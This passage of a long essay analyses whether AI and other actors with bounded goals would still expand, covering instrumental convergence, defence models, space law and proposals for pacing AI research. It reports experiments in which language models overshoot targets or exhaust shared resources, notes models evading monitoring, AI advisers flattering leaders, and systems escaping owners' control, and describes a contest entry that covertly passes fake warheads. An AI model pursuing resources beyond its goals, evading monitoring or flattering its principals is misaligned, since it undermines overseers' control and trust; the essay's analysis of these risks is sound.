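Rivals are a harder problem because they can attack every copy at once. Suppose that an actor faces a threat of strength T, and that if it devotes y units to defence, it survives with probability y/(y + T). One more unit raises that probability by T/(y + T)². If the goal is worth 1 to the actor, it stops adding to its defences when this gain equals the cost c, at

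y = √(T/c) − T

| Strength of the threat | Defence if a unit costs 1/10,000 of the goal's value | Defence if a unit costs 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 units (99% safe) | 999 units (99.9% safe) |
| 100 | 900 units (90% safe) | 9,900 units (99% safe) |
| 2,500 | 2,500 units (50% safe) | 47,500 units (95% safe) |

When the threat is 100 and growth is easy, an actor that needs 10 units for its goal wants 9,900 more to protect them, which is almost everything in the hundred-actor world. But a larger threat doesn't always lead to more defence. When growth is harder, an actor facing a threat of 10,000 or more wouldn't defend itself at all, because no amount of defence would be worth the effort.

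The longer an actor wants to keep what it has, the more it gains from safety. If it runs a one in 10,000 risk of destruction each year, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Cutting the risk to a tenth would raise that to 90 percent. But growth can alarm neighbours, and if each extra unit of resources also increases the threat from them, an actor may be safer if it stays small.

### Actors with several goals

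Most actors will have more than one goal, and a single insatiable goal, however weak, can keep an actor expanding after its other goals are satisfied. Suppose an actor has three goals, each fully satisfied by 10 units of resources, and also a slight liking for paper clips. Each unit it uses for paper clips is worth a millionth as much to it as fully satisfying one of the three goals. After its first 30 units, it puts every further unit into paper clips, and it keeps acquiring more as long as getting each one means giving up less than that millionth.

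But an actor's other goals can also hold it back, if they make the means of expansion objectionable. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives himself as an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

Thorstad uses the example to separate three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The first is that resources and power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. The third and strongest is that these agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence don't establish this third claim.

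The main formal result he criticises is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, where it can then move among several states. If we take any assignment of rewards to these states and rearrange the rewards in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms contain more states that might hold the highest reward. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

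Thorstad objects that agents don't get their goals in training through random swaps of rewards. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her narrowly avoided wanting to rob her. He also imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there, so developers could use it to make them harmless. If that seems absurd because the states are so alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

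The theorem also has little to do with satiable goals in particular. If an actor is content in every state where it holds at least 10 units, swapping its rewards among states mostly produces actors that are content in an arbitrary set of states, regardless of how many units they hold.

Thorstad's objections are strong against the prediction that AI systems would overthrow humanity for resources. They apply less to the cosmic commons, because taking a comet that nobody owns requires no ruthlessness. An actor with his scruples would leave the bank alone but might still collect 9,900 units of unclaimed matter as a precaution. It would hold back only if it cared about other actors who might want the matter later.

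To show that language models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can explain a limit well and still break it during a long task.

### Tests with language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models keep to bounded targets over many steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, one of them in two versions. They ran each one ten times per model, for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current state, its rewards so far and its earlier actions, and answered with one or two numbers.

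| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far past its target |
| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to neglect one goal |
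| Renewable food | Harvest potatoes without harming regrowth | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, then overconsumed one resource and ended 227 above the target. In another run, it increased its consumption by five units at almost every step, until it was taking 325 at a time and had overshot by nearly 11,000. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to divide 10 units per step between two open-ended goals, it started one run with a fairly even split but put all 10 into the same goal from the eleventh step. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, though GPT-4o mini still abandoned one goal in at least one run.

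Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for these patterns by hand and published no failure rates, so their experiment shows that such failures happen but not how often. Some runs went well throughout.

It also doesn't show that the models were aiming for more. Overshooting a target lowered their rewards, and they could see this at every step. One suspected cause is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that models which start to run away usually don't recover. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have contributed, but the models had little trouble with the single-target task, which used the same words. The difficulty seems to be keeping to two limits at once, as an actor with several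 satiable goals would have to do.

Both models were small, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Newer experiments have tested whether groups of models can avoid exhausting a shared resource, which is a slightly different question. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models harvested apples from trees that could die out. The models used up all the apples and trees in fewer than 250 steps, so the researchers ran their longest test only with people, who coped well with nearly all of its nine disruption scenarios.

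Better reasoning methods can help models restrain themselves. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language models using the method of that name kept a simulated fishery full for almost all of a 120-round game, ten times the usual length, while models using two other methods exhausted theirs earlier. The method was less reliable in harder games. Half the runs with a shared pasture had ended by round 12, and half of those with a pollution problem by round 28. If the risk was the same in every round, the chance of collapse per round was 5.6 percent for the pasture and 2.4 percent for pollution. When collapse is permanent, even a 5 percent risk per round makes it likely over a long game.

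The fishing models also weren't satiable. The game had a known end, and they emptied the fishery in the final rounds, when leaving fish in the water no longer had any value. Their earlier restraint was the kind of patience Shulman attributed to civilisations that expand first and build later. None of these experiments pitted a model with a limited goal against a rival with an unlimited one.

### Trade with an insatiable neighbour

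Satiable goals end the pressure to expand only if every actor has them, or if satiable actors can protect what they need from insatiable ones. One way to protect it might be to make themselves worth trading with.

Suppose an actor with the bounded curve and one with the linear curve each own 5,000 units. The bounded actor could give the linear actor 4,900 units and lose less than a ten-thousandth of its value, while the linear actor would nearly double its own. In return, the bounded actor might ask for protection, or for a promise that the linear actor won't use its resources in some way the bounded actor finds terrible.

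They can also trade risk. Suppose the bounded actor's only asset is a claim with equal chances of being worth 100 units or nothing. The claim gives it an expected utility of 0.5. If the linear actor buys the claim for 20 units, the bounded actor's utility rises to 0.86, and the linear actor gains 30 units on average.

In work for Forethought in 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse thought that trade between groups with different values could give several of them much of what each wanted, but that threats could destroy a large part of the gain.

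A contented actor is an easy target for threats because everything it values may sit in a few units. If a rival can destroy those units using few resources, it can demand all the others. The contented actor then hands over the same 4,900 units as before and gets only the safety it already had. Its goal may also have an upper limit but no lower one. An actor that wants one small, happy settlement may regard every suffering mind, anywhere, as a further loss, so a rival could extort resources from it by threatening to create such minds. The contented actor could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but this protects it only if rivals believe it. Otherwise, it has to endure any threats they carry out.

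Even honest trade doesn't slow the replacement of satiable actors. The first bargain raises the linear actor's share of the stock from half to 99 percent, and the satiable actor, left with 1 percent, then depends on the linear actor to keep its promise.

### Whether war in space favours defenders

A contented actor would need no such promise if it could easily defend what it held. It might do so with the scorched-earth threat in *Space races*, to burn a system rather than surrender it. How well this deters invaders depends on whether they believe it. If an invasion uses up resources worth 1 percent of the system, the invader gains on average unless the owner is at least 99 percent likely to burn everything. A contented owner may struggle to convince invaders that it would. Suppose it holds 100 units, needs 10, and the invader offers to leave it those 10. The owner would lose everything by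 burning the system and nothing it values by giving in. Its threat is therefore least believable when the invader wants only what the owner could spare. An AI owner might solve this by making the burning automatic, but a false alarm could then set it off.

Phil Torres, writing in Nautilus in 2018, argued that space would be permanently insecure. Torres was writing about evolved and modified descendants of humanity spread over many worlds, but most of the argument would apply to AI systems too. As populations diverge, they find it harder to understand and therefore to trust one another. Each builds defences that its neighbours can't distinguish from preparations for an attack, so the neighbours arm too. International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

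On Earth, governments keep such fears in check, but Torres thinks space is too big to police. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, which is about 20 light-years away, and its home government would wait another 20 years to hear that it had arrived. Deterrence might also fail, because among billions of civilisations a victim may not know whom to punish, and because defences have often lagged behind new weapons. An actor that merely feared a future attack could then have reason to strike first.

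*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply in the journal *Futures*, disputes this picture. It argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentration of force, unless the attacker had far better technology. They could also destroy most of what an invader came for. Plunder would make little sense while undefended stars remained, and billions would remain even if colonists had claimed 99 percent of the galaxy. Its harshest criticism is of Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy in more than 3,000 suns and at least ten million years.

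Distance seems to favour defenders against an invading fleet, since it makes invasion hard for the same reason it makes policing hard. It gives less protection against an actor that strikes out of fear, because such an attacker need not send an army and doesn't care whether the owner destroys the system. Still, striking first is usually a bad choice. If an actor thinks a neighbour has a 1 percent chance of ever destroying it, and a failed strike would mean its own destruction, it should strike only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success. With a hundred such neighbours, the chance that at least one destroys it is 63 percent, but eliminating one of them barely reduces that risk and may frighten the other ninety-nine.

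The point about undefended stars holds only while some remain. An insatiable actor would eventually claim them all. The reply suggests that it might then prefer to move on to other nearby galaxies, but this only postpones the problem. The reply also accepts the main premise about selection, saying that a maximiser of spaceships would easily defeat a maximiser of paper clips and would be far more likely to fill the universe with its values. This is hard to reconcile with the reply's claim elsewhere that future civilisations will have left the drives of natural selection behind.

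The reply also predicts that dangerous ideologies will spread more by radio signals and self-copying software than by conquest, and it assumes that defences against them will improve. For actors that are software, such ideologies may be a more serious threat than conquest, because even a garrison able to hold a star system against any fleet would be no use if a message could change its goals.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone should be confident that war in space favours defence. The reply concedes that there have been no serious strategic studies of interstellar war.

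### How an arms race can make a contented actor expand

Suppose that two neighbours each need only 10 units for their goals. Each thinks there is a probability a that the other will attack with everything it has built for defence. Let d be the defensive advantage, so that one unit of defence is worth d units of attack. An actor with y units of defence then survives an attack by z units with probability dy/(dy + z). Each keeps building until the gain from another unit equals its cost c. As their positions are identical, both end up with

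y = a × d / ((d + 1)² × c)

The table shows the result if a unit costs a ten-thousandth of the goal's value.

| Defensive advantage | Units each builds if it is sure of an attack | If it sees a 10% chance | If it sees a 1% chance | Chance of surviving an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 50% |
| 10 | 826 | 83 | 8 | 91% |
| 100 | 98 | 10 | 1 | 99% |

In the top row, two actors that want 10 units apiece can each end up building 2,500 more, which makes them no safer than if each had built just one. This is the same as Dai's contest over a galaxy, except that neither actor wants the prize. If each actor thinks an attack is 10 percent likely rather than certain, the build-up falls to a tenth, about the same reduction as raising the defensive advantage from 1 to between 30 and 40.

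Lower unit costs would undo much of this. If self-copying industry reduced the cost of a unit to a millionth of the goal's value, every unit count in the table would be a hundred times as large. Two actors that were sure an attack would come would then build about 9,800 units each, even with a hundredfold defensive advantage.

An insatiable neighbour is worse than a frightened one because it keeps expanding past all of these figures. In this model, survival depends on the ratio between the two sides' forces. With a hundredfold advantage, an actor needs about as many units as its neighbour to have a 99 percent chance of surviving. With a ten-thousandfold advantage, it needs only 1 percent as many, but if the neighbour doubles its forces every year, the actor must do the same to keep that chance.

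Scorched earth would work differently, because the equipment an owner needs to burn its own system depends on the size of the system, not on the size of the attacking fleet. If that fixed amount is enough for defence, a contented actor can build it once and stop. If defence instead depends on the ratio of forces, the actor has to keep growing as fast as the expander, and a neighbour counting its factories couldn't tell it from an expander.

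## Agreements, property rights and enforcement

An actor content with what it has may still need to grow to match its neighbour's forces, but it could stop if something else restrained the neighbour. Assadi lists a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage as possible remedies. If all three are missing, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid a future that almost no one would have chosen.

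### The odds that every remedy fails

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an unchosen future:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The result is a lower bound because a remedy could exist and still not help. For example, a world government might permit the race even though it could have stopped it. The probabilities in this table are invented because Assadi doesn't advocate any particular estimate.

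| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Gloomy about everything | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Hopeful only about coordination | 80% | 5% | 80% | 3.2% |

To get below 1 percent, a person has to be fairly confident of all three remedies or almost certain of one. Someone who gives two of them a 20 percent chance each must be more than 98 percent sure of the third.

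The probabilities must be conditional, because whatever prevents a world government may also prevent coordination. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, and each remedy has a 20 percent chance of failing in the first kind and an 80 percent chance in the second. Each remedy fails half the time overall, so multiplying the overall rates gives a 25 percent chance that both fail. The actual chance is 34 percent, because the failures cluster in the second kind of world. With a 50 percent chance that defence is weak, the bound is 17 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

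For unclaimed resources, the factor for defence should arguably not apply, which raises the bound back to 34 percent. Assadi's historical example supports this. Farmers took nearly all the good land on the major continents, but hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

A world government might form because national elites gradually hand over power, or because one country conquers the rest. Existing global bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withdraws that help if it thinks they are building weapons. On conquest, Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to,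 say, 95. The 95 percent figure seems too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same growth from 15 percent would give a country about three quarters of the total.

A world government would also have to last. Assadi points out that if one ruled for a million years and then broke up, it would have covered only a tiny part of the Earth's remaining time. It could still have a permanent effect if it had divided up the resources before it broke up and the owners could defend their shares.

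### Why rational actors fail to agree

Without a world government, actors have to bargain. Following the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi gives two reasons why even rational actors may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. They may have private information about their own strength, and they may be unable to commit to keeping their word.

Suppose two states dispute 100 units, and a war would use up 10 units on each side. If both know the first state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 units by fighting and its rival expects 30. Both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 units to war. But if each thinks it has a 65 percent chance, each expects 55 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both.

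The states can't always solve this by showing each other the evidence. The United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike without helping an enemy to destroy them. Cryptography might help, because a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might one day use one to prove that enough of its missiles would survive, while keeping their locations secret. AI systems might also be able to show each other their intentions more reliably than human leaders can. But technology may improve deception just as much, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be larger.

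AI could also reduce misjudgement. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had foreseen how large it would become. An AI adviser might have warned them of this. Such advisers would help less if they had learned to say what their leaders wanted to hear.

Commitment is difficult because an agreement can change who is stronger. For example, a state that peacefully accepts 60 percent of a disputed territory may use that land to demand the rest. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty hand over large deposits in advance and lose them if they cheat. Assadi suggests extending this idea to other agreements, including peace treaties.

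Deposits work best against small violations by wealthy actors. If cheating gains an actor 10 units and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than 20 units to deter cheating. In the hundred-actor case, however, an actor that holds 10 units could gain another 9,000 by breaking an agreement to stop. Even if inspectors caught every violation, depositing all 10 units would not be enough to deter it.

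Another proposal, from Bostrom and Shulman, is that rivals jointly build robots to enforce their agreement. Each side would then have to trust software that the other helped write. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows why this is risky. Competitors had to write an innocent-looking program for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly accept fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analysed during an inspection, so that an object with only a tiny amount of fissile material could pass. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have exposed this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

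Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly, as some writers expect, by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another from their code than people learn from a brain scan. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others would trust them more, but a rival would still have to check that the readable system was the one making the decisions.

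Bargaining would be easier if actors wanted the same things. Assadi suggests that some disagreements about values are really about facts, and that people might come to share values after enough reflection. This offers less hope with an expansion maximiser, which could agree with everyone about the facts and still want to expand.

### What an agreement has to do

People have solved some commons problems without a state. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat moved one spot over every day, so everyone eventually fished the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

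The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied Alanya and many other cases, including farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have shared common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who have shared scarce water. She found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders.

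An agreement among AI actors could stop selection for expansion only if it allotted unclaimed resources or limited how fast anyone could take them. The parties would also need to detect and punish violations and bind their successors.

If the hundred actors divided the 10,000 units equally at the start, each would own 100. The contented actors would have ten times what they need, and the insatiable one would have 1 percent of the total instead of about 90 percent. But the contented actors would leave 8,910 units unused. The parties would have to guard those units and might have to forbid their sale, because a contented owner has little reason to refuse an offer.

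If the parties limited growth instead, inspectors would need to measure it very accurately. Suppose a hundred equal actors agree to grow by no more than 1 percent a year, and one secretly grows by 1.5 percent. After 1,000 years, it holds 58 percent of the group's resources.

Binding successors is harder still if there are many of them. If each of 1,000 colonies has a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of renouncing the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it for 1,000 years is about one in 22,000. Faithful copying could make renunciation much rarer. Otherwise the agreement has to survive some defections, so the remaining colonies must be able to contain a defector wherever it appears.

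In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues, language models face a small version of this problem. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch, and then they can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fishery collapses. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute. The best of the 15 models the team tested kept the resource going for all 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and most did far worse. Communication helped, as did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

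Under the rules of the lake, a single cheat can ruin an agreement. Five agents can catch 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave will double to 100. If one of them takes 20 tonnes a month while the others keep to 10, the lake is empty in the third month. The other four can save it by cutting their catch to 7.5 tonnes each, but then the cheat catches almost three times as much as each of them, so cheating would spread in a population where agents imitate the most successful.

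Newer methods, such as the one in *Theory of Scene*, have done much better with fisheries but have been less reliable with pastures. The agents in these experiments also had to stay beside the resource they were using up, whereas an actor at a frontier can take what it wants and leave.

### Why the rules must come before the ships

Once an actor has left the solar system, enforcement becomes very difficult. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) concluded in *Outrunning the law* that if others tried to police a group in deep space, its most likely options would be to flee at a substantial fraction of the speed of light or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. They assume that future settlers can turn any new resources into more factories, which would let any reasonably large spacefaring group do either fairly easily.

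Even faster police can take many years to catch a fugitive travelling near the speed of light. If a fugitive leaves at 90 percent of the speed of light and police follow a year later at 99 percent, they catch up 11 years after the fugitive left, nearly 10 light-years from home. With the same head start, a fugitive travelling at 99 percent is caught by police travelling at 99.5 percent only after 199 years, having passed many stars where it could have stopped to build more ships.

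Punishing a settled colony takes even longer. If a colony 1,000 light-years away breaks the rules, its home government hears about it 1,000 years later, and ships travelling at 99 percent of light speed need another 1,010 years to get there. A colony that doubled its industry every decade would have run out of local matter long before the ships arrived, so the threat of punishment from home would deter very little. New rules would also reach distant colonies too late to affect the race.

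Because distant violations would be hard to correct, the parties could agree on rules before anyone leaves and have every probe carry a copy of the agreement and a system that stops the probe from breaking it. Or they could jointly send guardians to all the stars within reach, so that anyone who fled would find them already occupied. Armstrong and colleagues note that a group could use mass expansion in this way to prevent others from escaping. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, the parties would have enough resources to do it. But whoever controlled the guardians would control the stars, and a flaw in the guardians' software would be as hard to correct as any other distant violation.

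Agreeing on rules before anyone launches takes time, but even a 1,000-year delay matters little if everyone waits. The danger is that a party launches during the negotiations, so a temporary ban on launches would have to come before the agreement.

### What space law permits

Existing law does very little to establish or enforce property rights in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all countries explore and use space but bars them from claiming sovereignty over any part of it, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. It makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. It doesn't specify whether someone who mines metal from an asteroid owns the metal.

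A 2015 US law allows American citizens and companies to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space, though Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, and dozens of other countries have since joined. The signatories also agree that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

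So under American law a company may own any metal it removes from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself. This rewards whoever digs fastest, and none of the treaty, the 2015 law or the Accords limits how much anyone may take. The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to manage them, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

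The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a mining site or base where other countries are supposed to coordinate their activities to avoid interference. The zones are temporary and end when the operation does, but a Dyson swarm might operate for billions of years, so a zone around it would amount to permanent possession. The Accords are not legally binding, and a country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. No government would be supervising an AI system that had escaped its owner's control.

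### Pacing AI and the choice of what to cap

The closest current attempt to slow a race among AI developers concerns automated AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction, and any agreement to do this needs to be based on something measurable.

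In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

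The omission is large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. If companies limited only the first stage, they would have a reason to put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks. He proposes considering together what the finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check these measures.

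Limits on computing power may be hard to enforce, even though data centres are large and hard to hide. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which he attributes to rapid progress in algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If dangerous systems need less computing power than the monitored clusters contain, someone could train one elsewhere.

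In one reply, a commenter guesses that a leading model from earlier in 2026 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that later improvements could cut this to a third. A limit of 2 × 10²⁶ would have blocked the original model but would allow an equivalent one built with those improvements. If algorithms improved by the same factor every year, the limit would have to fall 243-fold in five years to keep blocking the same capability. The commenter adds that stronger models still need more operations, so how much this weakens an agreement depends on which capabilities are dangerous.

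Limits on hardware could still work if they applied to research as a whole. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, responds to an estimate that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. He puts AI's share below 50 percent once growth in computing power for research is counted separately, and he takes this as support for restricting that power. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

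progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and shift most of it away from capabilities research. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to this research. If a cap reduced that share to 15 percent and labour stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would continue at about 52 percent of its previous speed. If AI did all the research labour, and the cap cut that labour in the same proportion, progress would slow to about 23 percent of its previous speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI research by a year. They think this is probably too little on its own, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

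Detecting cheats is a problem here too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic disclosure isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face pressure to exploit its loopholes. They think the error could be about 6 percent with stronger auditing. If that meant 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a cheat could use 21 percent for research instead of 15, and by the same formula would progress about 16 percent faster than an honest rival with the same labour.

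An agreement about sunlight or matter could fail in the same way as a limit on training runs. Suppose that each actor may use only a fixed amount of energy, but every decade better designs double the number of probes it can build with that energy. After a century, it can build 1,024 times as many without breaking any rule. The parties would do better to limit launches or claims directly. Limits on energy would become more reliable if technology stopped improving, as Hanson assumes it eventually will, but the first ships might leave before then.

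### Those who refuse and those who threaten

Agreements can help prevent wasteful races, which nobody wants. They do much less to stop expansion maximisers from replacing other actors, because the maximisers gain nothing from slowing down. Carlsmith compares such a maximiser to a player in a repeated game who always defects, even when others cooperate. The other actors could still agree to restrain a maximiser by force if they act while it is near enough and weak enough. Greenblatt expects negotiation to be fairly easy because he thinks strong preferences for expansion for its own sake are unlikely.

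Even parties willing to agree may not get equal terms. Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, of whom at most one can win. The cautious player values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. The ruthless player values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first. It can surrender, pass, or take a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both players. If it passes, the ruthless player gets the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

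The ruthless player would gamble if its turn came, because a 60 percent chance of victory is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance only 1.5. The cautious player can work this out, so it values passing at 1.2, gambling at 1.8 and surrender at 2, and it surrenders. Nobody gambles and nothing burns, but the ruthless player gets everything. If the cautious player had cared as little about the ruthless player's victory as the ruthless player cared about the cautious player's, it would have gambled.

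Better commitment technology might improve the cautious player's position. If the cautious player could bind itself to pass, the ruthless player could expect only 1.8 from gambling, so it might accept an enforceable lottery that gave it slightly more than a 60 percent chance of victory. That lottery would be worth almost 2.4 to the cautious player. But if the ruthless player refused the lottery or didn't believe the commitment, there would be a 40 percent chance of ruin. An actor that cares strongly about avoiding ruin may reasonably decline to make the commitment.

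A civilisation that restrained all its own members could still meet one that had not. Finnveden points out that the same problem would arise each time civilisations from different planets met. An audience member raised this with Carlsmith, who accepted that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to fully grown expanders or get caught in an arms race with them. He doubts that such a meeting will happen, because he thinks life is probably very rare.

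### A power that could forbid expansion

A singleton would have the easiest task in one respect, since it wouldn't need its rivals' consent. Carlsmith suggests it might ban the creation of expansion maximisers, or limit space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, technology or military power. He compares such rules to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The singleton would be suppressing actors that had done nothing wrong, based on a prediction of what they might become.

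Even a well-meaning ruler might fail at this. It would have to foresee new kinds of competitor and prevent rivalry within its own institutions without freezing its own values and knowledge. Carlsmith worries that people who favour central control tend to imagine the version they would like best but get a worse one, which might be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and hostile to anything new.

A bad world government might also be unusually hard to remove. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Its subjects would have no foreign country to compare it with. Hanson has the milder worry that, without competition, a world government would gradually decay, as old firms and legal systems seem to.

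Whether the remedy is worth these risks depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a ban on expansion would reduce the chance of an unchosen future from 20 percent to 5 percent, but would add a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the unchosen future were more than two thirds as bad as the tyranny. Assadi leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be, and thinks encouraging coordination among many actors may be more promising than promoting a world government. He also suspects that any deliberate effort may have little effect. If competition has mostly determined the course of history, there is reason both to fear an unchosen future and to doubt that anyone can prevent it.

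How intrusive an enforcer would have to be depends partly on physics. Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying machine weighs only 30 grams, so searching for such machines would mean searching everywhere. Fast launches are easier to spot because accelerating 30 grams to 99 percent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as a four-megaton bomb releases, even without fuel for braking. Reaching 1 percent of light speed takes only about 37,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what three or four American homes use in a year. At that speed the machine would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and police could easily overtake it if they knew it had left. If the enforcer had first claimed the nearby stars and posted guardians there, it could let slow probes go and deal with them when they arrived, and it would have less reason to search every workshop at home.
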